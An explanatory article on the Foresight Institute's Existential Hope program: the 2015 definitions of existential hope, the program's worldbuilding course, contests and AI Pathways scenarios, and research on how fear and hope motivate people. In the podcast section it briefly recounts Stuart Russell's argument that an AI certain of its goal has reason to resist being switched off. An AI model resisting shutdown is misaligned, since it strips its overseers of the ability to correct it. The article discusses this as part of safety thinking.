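# The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program and the case for positive visions of the future

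## What existential hope means and how the program began

Existential Hope is a program of the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that supports work on AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology and neurotechnology. Allison Duettmann, who later ran the institute, started the program as a website, and Beatrice Erkers now directs it. Its staff think that public attention goes mostly to threats, so people who care about the long-term future hear much more about what to avoid than about what to build. The program's stated aim, according to the institute's *Existential Hope* page, is to "empower coordination towards flourishing futures". The staff ask scientists, engineers and writers what a very good future would look like, and share the answers through a podcast, prizes and written scenarios.

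The name plays on "existential risk", the chance of an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the potential value of its future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the standard reason for caring about even small risks of this kind: with so much at stake, a tiny reduction in their probability could have enormous expected value. The case for existential hope uses the same reasoning.

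### The 2015 definitions

The phrase "existential hope" comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report by two Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015). They were mainly trying to define existential catastrophe, and they tested each definition they considered until it failed.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. "Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" gives a counterexample in which a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and kills everyone. Under the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime became impossible to overthrow, and after that it was only a matter of time before something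 killed everyone.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it more broadly to include the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. This definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then suppose that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. It seems wrong to say that the takeover is no longer a catastrophe, since people would have all the same reasons to prevent it. But calling it one becomes odd if humanity does escape, because then the loss was never permanent. They conclude that the problem is Bostrom's wording, which treats potential as something a civilization either has or has lost, although it comes in degrees.

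Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. "Value" here stands for whatever people care about and want in the world.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 50. A tyranny then takes over, leaving humanity a 1 in 10 chance of ever escaping. For simplicity, assume that a future under the tyranny is worth nothing and that escape restores the full value of 50. The expected value is now 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes nine-tenths of the expected value, and this can be judged without waiting to learn whether the tyranny is permanent. If the last way out later closes, the value drops from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as a second catastrophe,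 since it removes all the remaining expected value.

Now suppose that people do escape, and the expected value jumps from 5 back to 50. The definition covers only the fall, so the report adds the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe", using the Greek prefix for "good", to describe the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

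"Existential hope" is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, that chance is 1 in 10, and it accounts for all of the remaining expected value of 5. Raising the chance to 2 in 10 would therefore double the expected value of the future, even before anyone had gone free. Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the practical lesson that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as try to avoid catastrophes.

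Their real-world examples are mostly very old. The origin of life probably qualifies, because a planet may have had a far more valuable future with life than without it. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may qualify too, to the extent that they were not inevitable. More generally, getting past any "great filter" qualifies. This is the economist Robin Hanson's term for a step that life is very unlikely to pass. Passing it makes the good future beyond it much more probable, so that future adds much more to the sum.

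Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that the lesson is in one sense not new. Bostrom already defines catastrophe relative to the best humanity could become, so failing to reach a eucatastrophe is a catastrophe. But they argue that people think more easily about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to speak of a missed eucatastrophe than of a catastrophe lasting billions of uneventful years.

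### How useful the concept is in practice

Greaves adopts the idea but defines an existential eucatastrophe slightly more tightly, as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. She adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates, and suggests settling space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as future ones. She also finds the concept useful for cases like the tyranny. In her version the chance of escape is about 1%, and an escape would count as a eucatastrophe following a catastrophe. This preserves the judgment that preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, while recognizing that things turned out far better than anyone had reason to expect.

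Greaves says that whether the concept helps people decide what to do depends on whether there are plausible eucatastrophes they can make more likely, and what resources that would take. She calls this question "somewhat open" and does not try to settle it.

She also shows that reducing risk and raising hope are often the same activity. Her argument is abstract, but it can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the future will be worth 100 if some development happens and 10 if it doesn't, with extinction at 0. If the odds are even, the expected value today is 55. Success would raise that value by 45, and failure would lower it by the same amount. Both changes are large relative to 55, so success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe. Improving the odds therefore lowers existential risk and raises existential hope at the same time.

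Avoiding catastrophe and seeking eucatastrophe are different aims when the odds are lopsided. With a 99% chance of success, the expected value is already 99.1. Success would add less than 1, which is close to the status quo, while failure would subtract 89.1, so there is a catastrophe to avoid but no eucatastrophe to seek. With a 1% chance, the expected value is 10.9, success would add 89.1, and failure would change almost nothing. On this model, existential hope is useful as a separate idea mainly when success is unlikely. Greaves mentions one more exception, which is similar to the point about lifeless planets. Building the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event and might be a eucatastrophe, but never building one is not naturally an event, so it would be strange to call it a catastrophe.

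This raises a problem for one passage in the 2015 report, where Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that some people avert specific threats and so reduce existential risk, while others try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes and so increase existential hope. Greaves finds the connection "obscure", and the criticism seems fair. If what comes is more danger, being well prepared for it is a general kind of risk reduction.

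### A probability and an attitude

The program took its name from the report but mostly uses it to mean an attitude, which a person can have or lack. In *What if the future could actually be good?*, the introduction to Existential Hope's newsletter, the team calls existential hope a "belief" that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. The team writes that good outcomes are possible, though nobody can guarantee them, and that what people choose to study and work on makes a difference. The 1 in 10 in the example, by contrast, is a fact about the world, or at least an estimate of one, and would be the same whether the people under the tyranny were cheerful or in despair.

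In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably think it might win. In fact, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. The population has plenty of hope in the everyday sense, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities, and on that reading these people have no existential hope. Greaves leans toward probabilities based on the available evidence, which would give them some existential hope until they learned the truth.

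The program can reasonably use the term for an attitude rather than a probability. Words change meaning, and a person can believe good futures are possible while thinking them unlikely. But the program cannot rely on the report for its justification. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define terms and recommend seeking eucatastrophes. They do not argue that picturing a good future helps bring it about. A hopeful attitude makes a good future more likely only if hopeful people do more or choose better, and their actions change the odds.

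### From a reading list to a program

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, long before the phrase existed. The institute works through grants, events, prizes and fellowships, according to its *About* page. Duettmann, who had studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, joined in 2015, the year the report came out.

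By early 2018, Allison Duettmann was keeping a collaborative index of readings, podcasts, organizations and people that inspired an optimistic long-term view, according to her SXSW speaker page. It was meant for anyone who wanted to improve the world and didn't know where to start. The index became existentialhope.com. Doug Moore (2018) reviewed the site that August for Clearer Thinking, which offers free courses on reasoning and decision-making. He found 24 pages of resources, including reading lists and suggestions for action, in Google Docs that anyone could comment on. The subjects ranged from existentialist philosophy to life extension, and one page dealt entirely with risks and threats. Duettmann told readers that she wanted to replace fatalism with "intelligent optimism", by which she meant the view that "sublime futures are within our reach — if we reach for them". She added that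 philosophizing would not be enough and that people needed tools for acting.

The idea spread quickly among people who already worked on existential risk. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Anders Sandberg (2018), a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, described a weekend that Duettmann had organized for Foresight, where participants discussed how to turn dystopias into utopias. He also reported that she was writing a book on existential hope. That December, he and Duettmann were among the six guests on the Future of Life Institute's *Planning for Existential Hope* (2018), a podcast episode about how to start moving toward a better future. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit best known for its work on the dangers of powerful technologies, later became a funder.

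In 2021 Foresight turned the theme into an online program. The program opened on February 25 with keynotes by Ord on existential risk and Duettmann on coordinating toward flourishing futures. A members' group then met on the fourth Thursday of each month. Foresight invited artists and activists to take part as well as scientists and philosophers.

On January 26, 2022, a member of the team rebuilding the website posted *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* (elte, 2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence. The team member called the website "long dormant" and complained that the effective altruism community put great effort into identifying threats to human existence, while very few people offered guidance on what to aim for instead. The team planned to sort the old material into a map of "both peril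 and promise", add a directory of projects and organizations, and send a monthly digest.

The relaunch that year reflected the popularity of cryptocurrency at the time. In a newsletter announcing the first of its "Monthly Hope Drops", the Foresight Institute offered a podcast episode, a digital artwork for sale as an NFT (a certificate of ownership recorded on a blockchain) and two bounties payable in the cryptocurrency ether. Peterson, the first podcast guest, suggested that reviving a dog after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperature) would be a hopeful event for humanity. An artist known as TTY made a picture of the event, and one bounty offered 0.15 ether for a story about the day it happened. The program was already using "hope" in a looser, everyday sense than its 2015 definition. A revived dog might be a milestone in longevity research, but it is hard to see how it could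 multiply the expected value of the whole future, as that definition requires.

The second bounty offered the same sum for a better word than "eucatastrophe". According to the newsletter, many people who heard the word thought it was a mispronunciation of "catastrophe".

The team later held an *Existential Hope Day satellite to EAG Bay Area February 27*, a one-day event alongside an effective altruism conference in California, with Ord, Hanson and Peterson as speakers. The program has since become a standing part of the institute, and its staff includes a communications specialist. The Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* page lists Erkers as the program's co-founder and director. This is consistent with Duettmann having started the website if the program is dated from the website's rebuilding.

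Duettmann was president and chief executive of the Foresight Institute until October 2026, according to the institute's *Allison Duettmann* page, and now sits on its board. Peterson, who co-founded the institute forty years earlier, is interim president. Erkers has stayed in her post, and the program continued during the change in leadership. Its $10,000 prize for hopeful memes closed to entries on November 1.

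The program's newsletter had more than 17,000 subscribers in the spring of 2026. Foresight also supports seven Existential Hope Fellows a year, early-career scientists and entrepreneurs, through a one-year fellowship. The strongest sign of outside confidence in the program is a $485,000 grant to expand it, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made public on July 17 in its listing *Foresight Institute* (2026). FLI wants the money to produce "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide how technology develops, and it wants people from more of the world to help create them.

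## How the program makes and spreads its visions

FLI's grant is for visions that people can act on. Explaining how people would reach a pleasant future takes much more work than describing one. The program has tried interviews, workshops, a course, contests and long written scenarios, which differ mainly in how closely they examine how people would get there.

The interviews appear on the Existential Hope Podcast, where guests explain how their work contributes to the future they hope for, according to the Foresight Institute. A recent episode with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is titled "The safest AI might be one that doesn't know what we want". Russell has argued for years that a machine certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, while one unsure of what people want has a reason to ask them and accept correction. In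 June 2026 the guest was Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation. Existential Hope titled his episode "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way". If that is right, hopeful stories could influence AI models as well as human readers.

Each interview records one person's hopes, and nobody has to reconcile them with the next guest's. The staff have made some attempt to compare the guests' hopes. In April 2026 they published an analysis of more than 100 conversations and essays on positive futures, in which they looked for the best technology that doesn't exist yet.

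### Six scenarios from a workshop

At the Existential Hope Day in 2023, the program asked people to write visions of the future together. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) contains six short scenarios from the workshop, which the Foresight Institute also shared with podcast listeners in *Six hopeful visions of the future*. In one, people live in habitats across space and keep fish ponds aboard their ships. In another, called "Flying Cows", cheap clean energy powers e-bikes that can fly over the countryside.

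"Good Singularity" is the most political of the six. Futurists use "singularity" for a period when technology advances so fast that nobody can predict life afterwards. In this version, technology grows at "an optimum rate" and stays aligned with human values. Everyone receives a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment from the state. People protect wildlife, and a "true truth system" makes all areas of society transparent and accountable.

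The participants also listed signs that the world was on its way there. Within ten years, there would be fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress. "Windfall trusts" would exist, presumably to share unusually large profits from AI. Activist groups would form faster, and the economy would thrive. After fifty years, the good world would have fully arrived.

Some of these are good indicators because people can check them. Researchers count wars, and pollsters regularly ask Americans what they think of Congress. But the scenario contains almost nothing about what would change the numbers. Approval of Congress might rise because Congress passed better laws, or because a foreign attack rallied the country behind its leaders. Only the first would be progress toward "Good Singularity", and a reader who wanted to help would not know what to work on.

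The nearest thing to a cause is a list of improvements in education, family structures, banking, government and the arts, but these are themselves parts of the good future and need explaining too. The truth system also needs explaining, since someone would have to run it and settle disputes about what is true, and people who profit from falsehoods would have good reason to oppose it. The participants assumed that AI would stay aligned with human values, which is what people who worry about existential risk most want to know how to achieve.

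It would be unfair to judge the workshop scenarios as plans, because Duettmann and Erkers wanted the day to clarify what positive futures might look like. Two of the other scenarios do at least name difficulties. "Flying Cows" mentions climate change and corporate control of AI as "massive challenges" on the way, but doesn't say how anyone overcame them.

### The worldbuilding course

In April 2025 the program launched a free online course in which students work out much more of the route to the future they imagine. It teaches worldbuilding, the practice of describing an imagined society in enough detail to check whether its parts fit together. Novelists do this to make a setting believable, and planners do it to find out whether a future they like makes sense. The team admitted in the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding hopeful AI futures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the course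 was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers who already knew about AI risk. They meant it for newcomers, especially people outside technical fields.

The course takes about an hour and a half. Each module has a short video, suggested reading and an assignment. According to the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, the lecturers include former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, historian and science fiction writer Ada Palmer, and Robert Lempert, who works on scenario planning at the RAND research institute.

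Participants build their world in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet*, where they all start from the same scenario for 2035 and must work out how to make it better. In this scenario, AI is powerful but remains a tool under human direction, and it has sped up progress in healthcare, energy, materials and space. It has also badly disrupted office and professional work. Regulation and income support have lagged behind, and many people have gained little.

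Suppose a participant doing the assignments takes hope from AI that helps doctors read scans. She writes a one-line vision, "To help rural clinics catch cancer early", and chooses a cheap scanner as her technology. She must then say how the scanner changes daily life, who drives its development, and whether its AI assists people or replaces them. Perhaps public health services pay for it, and a local nurse can now do a job that once needed a specialist in a distant city. She must also consider unintended consequences. A scanner that finds more tumors may raise more false alarms and send healthy people for surgery.

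Next she turns to institutions, listing three to five values and inventing a way of governing that upholds at least two of them. If she has chosen fairness and privacy, she might propose a public trust that holds the patients' scans and licenses them only to developers who agree to serve poor districts.

The next step is backcasting, which means working backward from a desired future to the steps that would lead to it. She summarizes her 2035 world and says what happened in 2030 and 2033 to bring it about. In a 2030 trial, nurses with the scanner might find as many tumors as specialists do, and by 2033 health services in ten countries might be paying for the scanner. She names an obstacle or an ethical tension, considers other paths the world could have taken, and suggests one thing somebody could do today. She also has to say which part of her plan is too idealistic and make it more realistic.

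"Good Singularity" lacked this. With the exercise, it would have had to explain what happened in 2030 to make Americans think better of Congress. The exercise could still be stricter. In proper backcasting, a participant would work back from 2035 to 2033 and then to 2030, asking each time what must already have been in place. The exercise's questions run forward in time, so a participant in a hurry can write an ordinary timeline without asking what each step depended on.

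For the final assignment, she names her world and gathers two technologies, a new or reformed institution, and a sector of society that has changed. She describes a major crisis and how people overcame it. Then she explains why the future is desirable and criticizes it once more, saying what might be too easy and what barrier could stand in the way.

The repeated self-criticism is a sensible but weak defense against wishful planning, because people are rarely the best judges of their own plans. The prompt also sets the largest assumption, that AI in 2035 is still a tool, so she never has to explain how rival companies and governments were persuaded to keep it one.

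Participants can put their finished worlds in a public gallery, anonymously if they like. In "The Open Horizon Network," the world has moved away from profit-driven digital monopolies. In "The Dawn of the Living Council," open-source AI has replaced centralized corporate networks that failed.

### Contests and a hackathon

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), not Existential Hope, ran the largest contest of this kind. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest offered prizes of up to $100,000 to teams that designed a plausible and attractive future containing strong AI, according to FLI's *Worldbuilding competition*. The contest is easy to mistake for the program's own because FLI now funds Existential Hope and had a similar motive, believing that the media's pictures of the future are overwhelmingly dystopian.

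Existential Hope held a worldbuilding challenge set in 2045. "Rising Choir", which won second place, imagines advanced AI and robots throughout everyday life, helping with work and personal care. In its world, a system called V.O.I.C.E. changes how people communicate and take part in democracy.

The program opened the AI Futures Challenge on May 12, 2026. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, alone or in a team, after finishing the course. The rules in Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* allowed AI tools and barred work that entrants had already published elsewhere. Entries closed on June 30, and winners were due in mid-July. The best world overall was to receive $5,000 of the $10,000 in prize money. Five prizes of $1,000 were for visuals, a transformative technology, an inspiring vision, a transformed sector and an institution.

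The staff judged entries on imagination, coherence, hopefulness and "ambition grounded in reality". The last meant that a reader should be able to trace a path from today's world to the imagined one. An entrant could win $1,000 for beautiful pictures, but none of the smaller prizes was for the best path or a convincing account of 2030.

The Meme Prize spreads visions more than it develops them. The program announced it in September 2025, offering $10,000 for the best meme with a scientifically grounded, positive view of the future. The Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* argues that short explanations and metaphors strongly influence how people think, and that most of the familiar ones about the future are gloomy. Its examples include *1984* and the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything of value to make paperclips.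 The program wanted equally memorable images of abundant clean energy or a world without infectious disease. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, was one of the judges.

For the second round, in 2026, Existential Hope accepted images, videos of under two minutes and short texts. Entrants had to post their work publicly and could not pay to promote it. The criteria were clarity and appeal, optimism and accuracy, creativity, and whether people would want to share the piece, however few followers its maker had. The staff chose the finalists, and the Foresight community then voted for a winner, due in mid-November. "Accuracy" meant only that the vision should be hopeful and possible. That is a loose standard, since many things are possible, but a stricter one would be hard to apply to a captioned picture.

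As part of the program, the Foresight Institute held a 48-hour hackathon in 2024 on institutions for advanced AI, with support from FLI. Teams produced proposals and prototypes. The Flourishing Foundation won, and later took the name Conscious Tech Collective.

### AI Pathways

The program's most detailed visions are the two reports it published in August 2025 under the name AI Pathways. Erkers wrote them with Linda Petrini. Both are about the world in 2035, and each includes a timeline, the conditions that make its future possible, and the tensions within it.

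The Foresight Institute wrote in its launch post that discussion of AI tends to focus on a few possibilities. Most involve centralized control, very fast progress, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Petrini and Erkers chose two alternatives that people often mention but rarely describe in practical detail.

The first is "Tool AI", capable AI that assists people and has little autonomy. One example is a program that predicts the shape of a protein for a biologist. An AI that is given the goal of curing a disease, and then hires staff and orders experiments on its own, has too much autonomy to qualify. Petrini and Erkers ask how many of the benefits that people expect from AGI could come from Tool AI instead.

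The second is "d/acc", short for decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term for a policy of speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. Vaccines and secure software are typical examples because they help defenders more than attackers. The idea is deliberately broad and covers many different projects, so it is hard to picture as a single society.

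Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and took the drafts through several rounds of comments. The launch post credits thirteen contributors for each future. Those for Tool AI include the economist Anton Korinek, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, co-author of the 2015 report. Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl contributed to the d/acc report, as did the founder of a project for open-source machinery, the head of a vaccine company, and Duettmann and Peterson of Foresight itself. Many of the d/acc contributors already build or promote this kind of technology, so they know the practical details but are probably not the people most likely to say that the whole idea won't work. The institute says that the contributors do not necessarily endorse the results.

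According to the Tool AI report, nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred that future, "at least for the near term". In the discussion below the post, the team said that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to a permanent one. Tool AI is attractive because it keeps options open. A society that starts with tools can still build AGI later, once it has adapted and prepared, but may find it impossible to go back after building AGI.

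People in the Tool AI world still lose wages to automation. If machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Petrini and Erkers imagine "capital dividend funds", national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories. The funds pay dividends to every citizen, so people receive some income from automation even if they lose their jobs to it.

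How much this would help depends on the size of the fund. In a country of 50 million people, a $1 trillion fund that pays out 5% a year would distribute $50 billion, or $1,000 per person each year. That would help, but it is too little to live on in a rich country. Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would remain a problem in their scenario.

In the d/acc world, communities own microgrids, which are small local networks of solar panels and batteries. These usually stay connected to the main grid, which lets the communities earn money from it. A community might store power at midday, when a megawatt-hour sells for $30, and sell it in the evening for $90. It would also earn money for helping to keep the grid stable. When the main grid fails, the microgrid disconnects and keeps supplying power. Software predicts demand and moves power between the grid, community batteries and fleets of electric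 vehicles.

Petrini and Erkers do supply a cause here. In their account, distributed energy spread because cheaper equipment and new sources of revenue made it profitable, rather than only good for the environment. The most successful projects stayed on the grid and sold services to it, and the income paid for the backup system. A reader can dispute this explanation, for instance by showing that batteries will cost too much, but can't dispute "Good Singularity" in the same way.

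The scenario's food system also favors backup over self-sufficiency. Local container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture, so a community has something to eat if supplies fail. Science becomes less centralized too. Researchers divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, commercial work and prediction markets, where people bet on whether a result will hold up. A scientist who lost a university post would have other ways to continue.

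Petrini and Erkers describe a serious drawback of microgrids, which they call "resilience inequality". Rich communities can afford backup systems that last for several days, while poor regions remain exposed to grid outages. If communities build microgrids because they are profitable, the places with the least money to invest will tend to get them last, even though they may need them most.

Erkers discussed the choice between safety and speed, and ways of combining the Tool AI and d/acc futures, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The two futures fit together well in some ways, since limited tools could run a microgrid or help design a vaccine. But they also conflict, because a Tool AI world lasts only as long as nobody builds highly autonomous systems, and preventing that might take a powerful authority, which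 supporters of d/acc have good reason to distrust.

The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes both scenarios as starting points for critique and "not predictions or endorsements". The institute's team recorded a podcast episode in which Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI and a contributor to the Tool AI report, tested that scenario's assumptions about incentives and legal liability. The team also turned milestones from both scenarios into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can estimate how likely each one is.

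## Whether positive visions keep people working

The Existential Hope program aims to collect "positive and possible" scenarios so that more people commit to creating a brighter future, according to the notes to *A Vision of Existential Hope for the New Year*, by Duettmann and Erkers. This can only work if picturing a good future makes people start working toward it or stops them from giving up.

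### The argument for positive goals

In March 2023 Duettmann took questions on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for people interested in technological and social progress. A reader asked whether it helped to talk about existential hope rather than existential risk, or whether setting one against the other missed the point. Duettmann (2023), in *AMA*, gave several reasons for preferring hope, and elsewhere in the thread she described a planned book that would offer alternatives to "the currently en vogue doomerism". Her answers and the program's stated purpose contain four claims, any of which could be true without the others: fear on its own makes people fatalistic, people drift toward whatever they focus on, shared goals make cooperation easier, and a goal keeps people working.

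The claim about drifting comes from Christine Peterson, who compares it to driving. She points out that people shouldn't stop at the side of a highway, because other drivers look at the stopped car and steer into it. Duettmann wonders whether a heavy focus on worst cases might steer society toward them in the same way. The argument is weak because it is not obvious what would steer a whole society toward what it focuses on, as a driver's hands tend to follow her eyes. There are possible answers, such as warnings that a rival may soon have a dangerous technology, which can persuade a government to race for it. But ignoring worst cases is also unsafe, just as it is unsafe for a driver never to look at the side of the road.

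On cooperation, Duettmann relies on Eric Drexler's argument that AI and automation will make working together much more rewarding. Suppose two countries must each make concessions worth 5 to cooperate. If cooperation brings each of them 6, the deal is hardly worth the trouble. If it brings each of them 100, refusing means giving up a net gain of 95, and a clear picture of the good outcome may help both sides see that. But a bigger prize is also more tempting to take by force, so the argument is strongest when neither side is confident of winning. Because the argument concerns incentives between rivals, experiments on individual motivation can do little to confirm or refute it.

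The reader replied that hope and risk might not be a trade-off. Duettmann's own example supports this. She favors differential technology development, which means building technologies that make people safer before those that endanger them. A team that makes software harder to attack reduces risk and brings a good future closer, much as Greaves's argument would predict. But even when the same work serves both aims, they can still compete for people's attention. Someone who spends an hour on a worldbuilding course doesn't spend that hour reading about engineered pandemics. Which is the better use of the hour depends partly on which is more likely to get people to act.

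### What fear does

Psychologists have tested fear much more thoroughly than hope. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. In each sample, one group received a more frightening message than the other, and researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The more frightening messages moved people toward the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who got the more frightening message would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

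Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they also assured people that they could act or that acting would help, and still had an effect of 0.21 without that assurance. Some theories predict that messages without it will backfire, but no condition the researchers examined made fear appeals counterproductive. In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. This counts against the claim that fear alone makes people fatalistic, at least in its simple form.

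The kind of assurance matters. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analyzed 158 comparisons, many of them from the same studies. Some fear appeals explained that the recommended action works, for example by adding to a warning about tetanus that the vaccine prevents it. These had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for appeals without that explanation. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference.

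This is a problem for anyone who wants to use fear to recruit people to work on AI risk, because no recommended action is as dependable as a vaccine. The work also goes on for years, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found a smaller effect when the message asked for things people must keep doing, such as exercise (0.21), than for things they do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43). About 80% of the comparisons in the later analysis concerned health. Messages about the environment or society had an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. That might be because one person's effort makes little difference to a problem shared by everyone, which is also true of existential risk. But only 11 comparisons were about the environment or society, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no reliable difference between topics.

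Most of this research also ended too soon to test what Duettmann is worried about. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted by timing, 194 had their outcomes measured on the same day. A frightening leaflet may get someone to book a vaccination that afternoon, even if ten years of reading about extinction would wear the same person down. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, a co-author of both analyses, recommended against relying only on fear. She thought that teaching people the skills they need would work better in most situations.

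### What hopeful news does

One experiment on climate change supports the program. As the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, participants read a news article that began with facts about global warming and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith that science could deal with it. These are changes in belief, though, and a person with great faith in science may leave the problem to scientists.

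Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, directly tested whether good news about carbon emissions motivates people to act on climate change. Growth in emissions had recently slowed, and in 2014 it had stopped for the first time in 40 years. They first surveyed 574 people and found that negative emotions were strongly related to wanting to act on climate change and feeling able to. Hope was much more weakly related to both. They then gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less. Hornsey and Fielding had thought good news might make people feel more effective, but it made them more complacent instead.

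These results are compatible because the two kinds of good news have different implications for the reader. An article about solutions describes things that would help if somebody did them. News that emissions have stopped growing suggests that others are already dealing with the problem. Existential Hope's scenarios are mostly about things that haven't happened yet, so the finding about complacency doesn't apply to them directly. It would apply if readers concluded that a good future would come regardless of what they did. A scenario that assumes AI stays aligned, without describing who kept it aligned, could easily leave that impression.

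### Fantasies and expectations

People also imagine scenarios, and imagining success can reduce the effort they put into achieving it. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, the psychologists Oettingen and Mayer (2002) distinguish positive expectations from positive fantasies. An expectation is a judgment that something good is likely to happen, while a fantasy is a pleasant image of it happening, however likely it is. A student can daydream about a wonderful job while thinking she will probably never get one.

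They measured both in four groups facing something difficult, then followed up to see how things turned out. In one study, final-year students at a Munich university who were looking for work rated their chances of finding a suitable position and reported how often they had positive and negative thoughts about starting work. Two years later, the researchers asked about job offers. In the other studies, participants finished a story and rated how pleasant their ending was. For example, a patient awaiting a hip replacement might imagine walking with friends after the operation and either keeping up easily or worrying about having to stop.

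The table gives one main outcome from each study. Correlations range from −1 (a perfect opposite) to 1 (a perfect match), and each figure is adjusted for the other kind of thinking.

| Participants | Outcome | Positive expectation | Positive fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 job seekers | Job offers within two years | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| 77 students with a crush | Starting a relationship within five months | 0.55 | −0.23 |
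| 117 psychology students | Improvement in course grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| 51 hip patients | Hip movement two weeks after surgery | 0.27 | −0.43 |

In every group, people who expected success did better and people with rosier fantasies did worse. Job seekers with more positive fantasies also sent out fewer applications (a correlation of −0.40), and the psychology students with more positive fantasies studied less. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that someone who enjoys success in her imagination feels less need to pursue it and doesn't prepare for what could go wrong.

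The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Without the adjustment for expectations, the correlation between fantasy and success was only −0.10 for both romance and grades, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers could reach only 40 of the 83 job seekers. They also didn't assign anyone to fantasize, so daydreaming may sometimes be a sign of low motivation rather than its cause.

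The results also don't show that making people more optimistic would make them work harder. Expectations reflect past performance, and a student who has always done well has good reason to expect to do well again. The job seekers who expected success didn't send out more applications than the others. Oettingen and Mayer do mention a program that built up the confidence of people who had been unemployed for more than a year and a half. Those people then received more job offers than an untreated group. That is better evidence that confidence helps, but finding a job depends much more on one's own efforts than preventing a global catastrophe does.

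Someone can have existential hope, in the program's everyday sense, while thinking a good future unlikely, so it is not quite an expectation, and it is not a fantasy either. But if that person spends a lot of time imagining beautiful scenarios, they would have highly positive fantasies and low expectations, which is the worst combination according to these results.

In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) tested cause and effect by assigning people to fantasize. In one experiment, 164 female students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, and the other half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and barely changed in the second. In another, 50 students imagined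 winning a $200 essay prize. Those who imagined everything going well felt less energetic than those who imagined problems.

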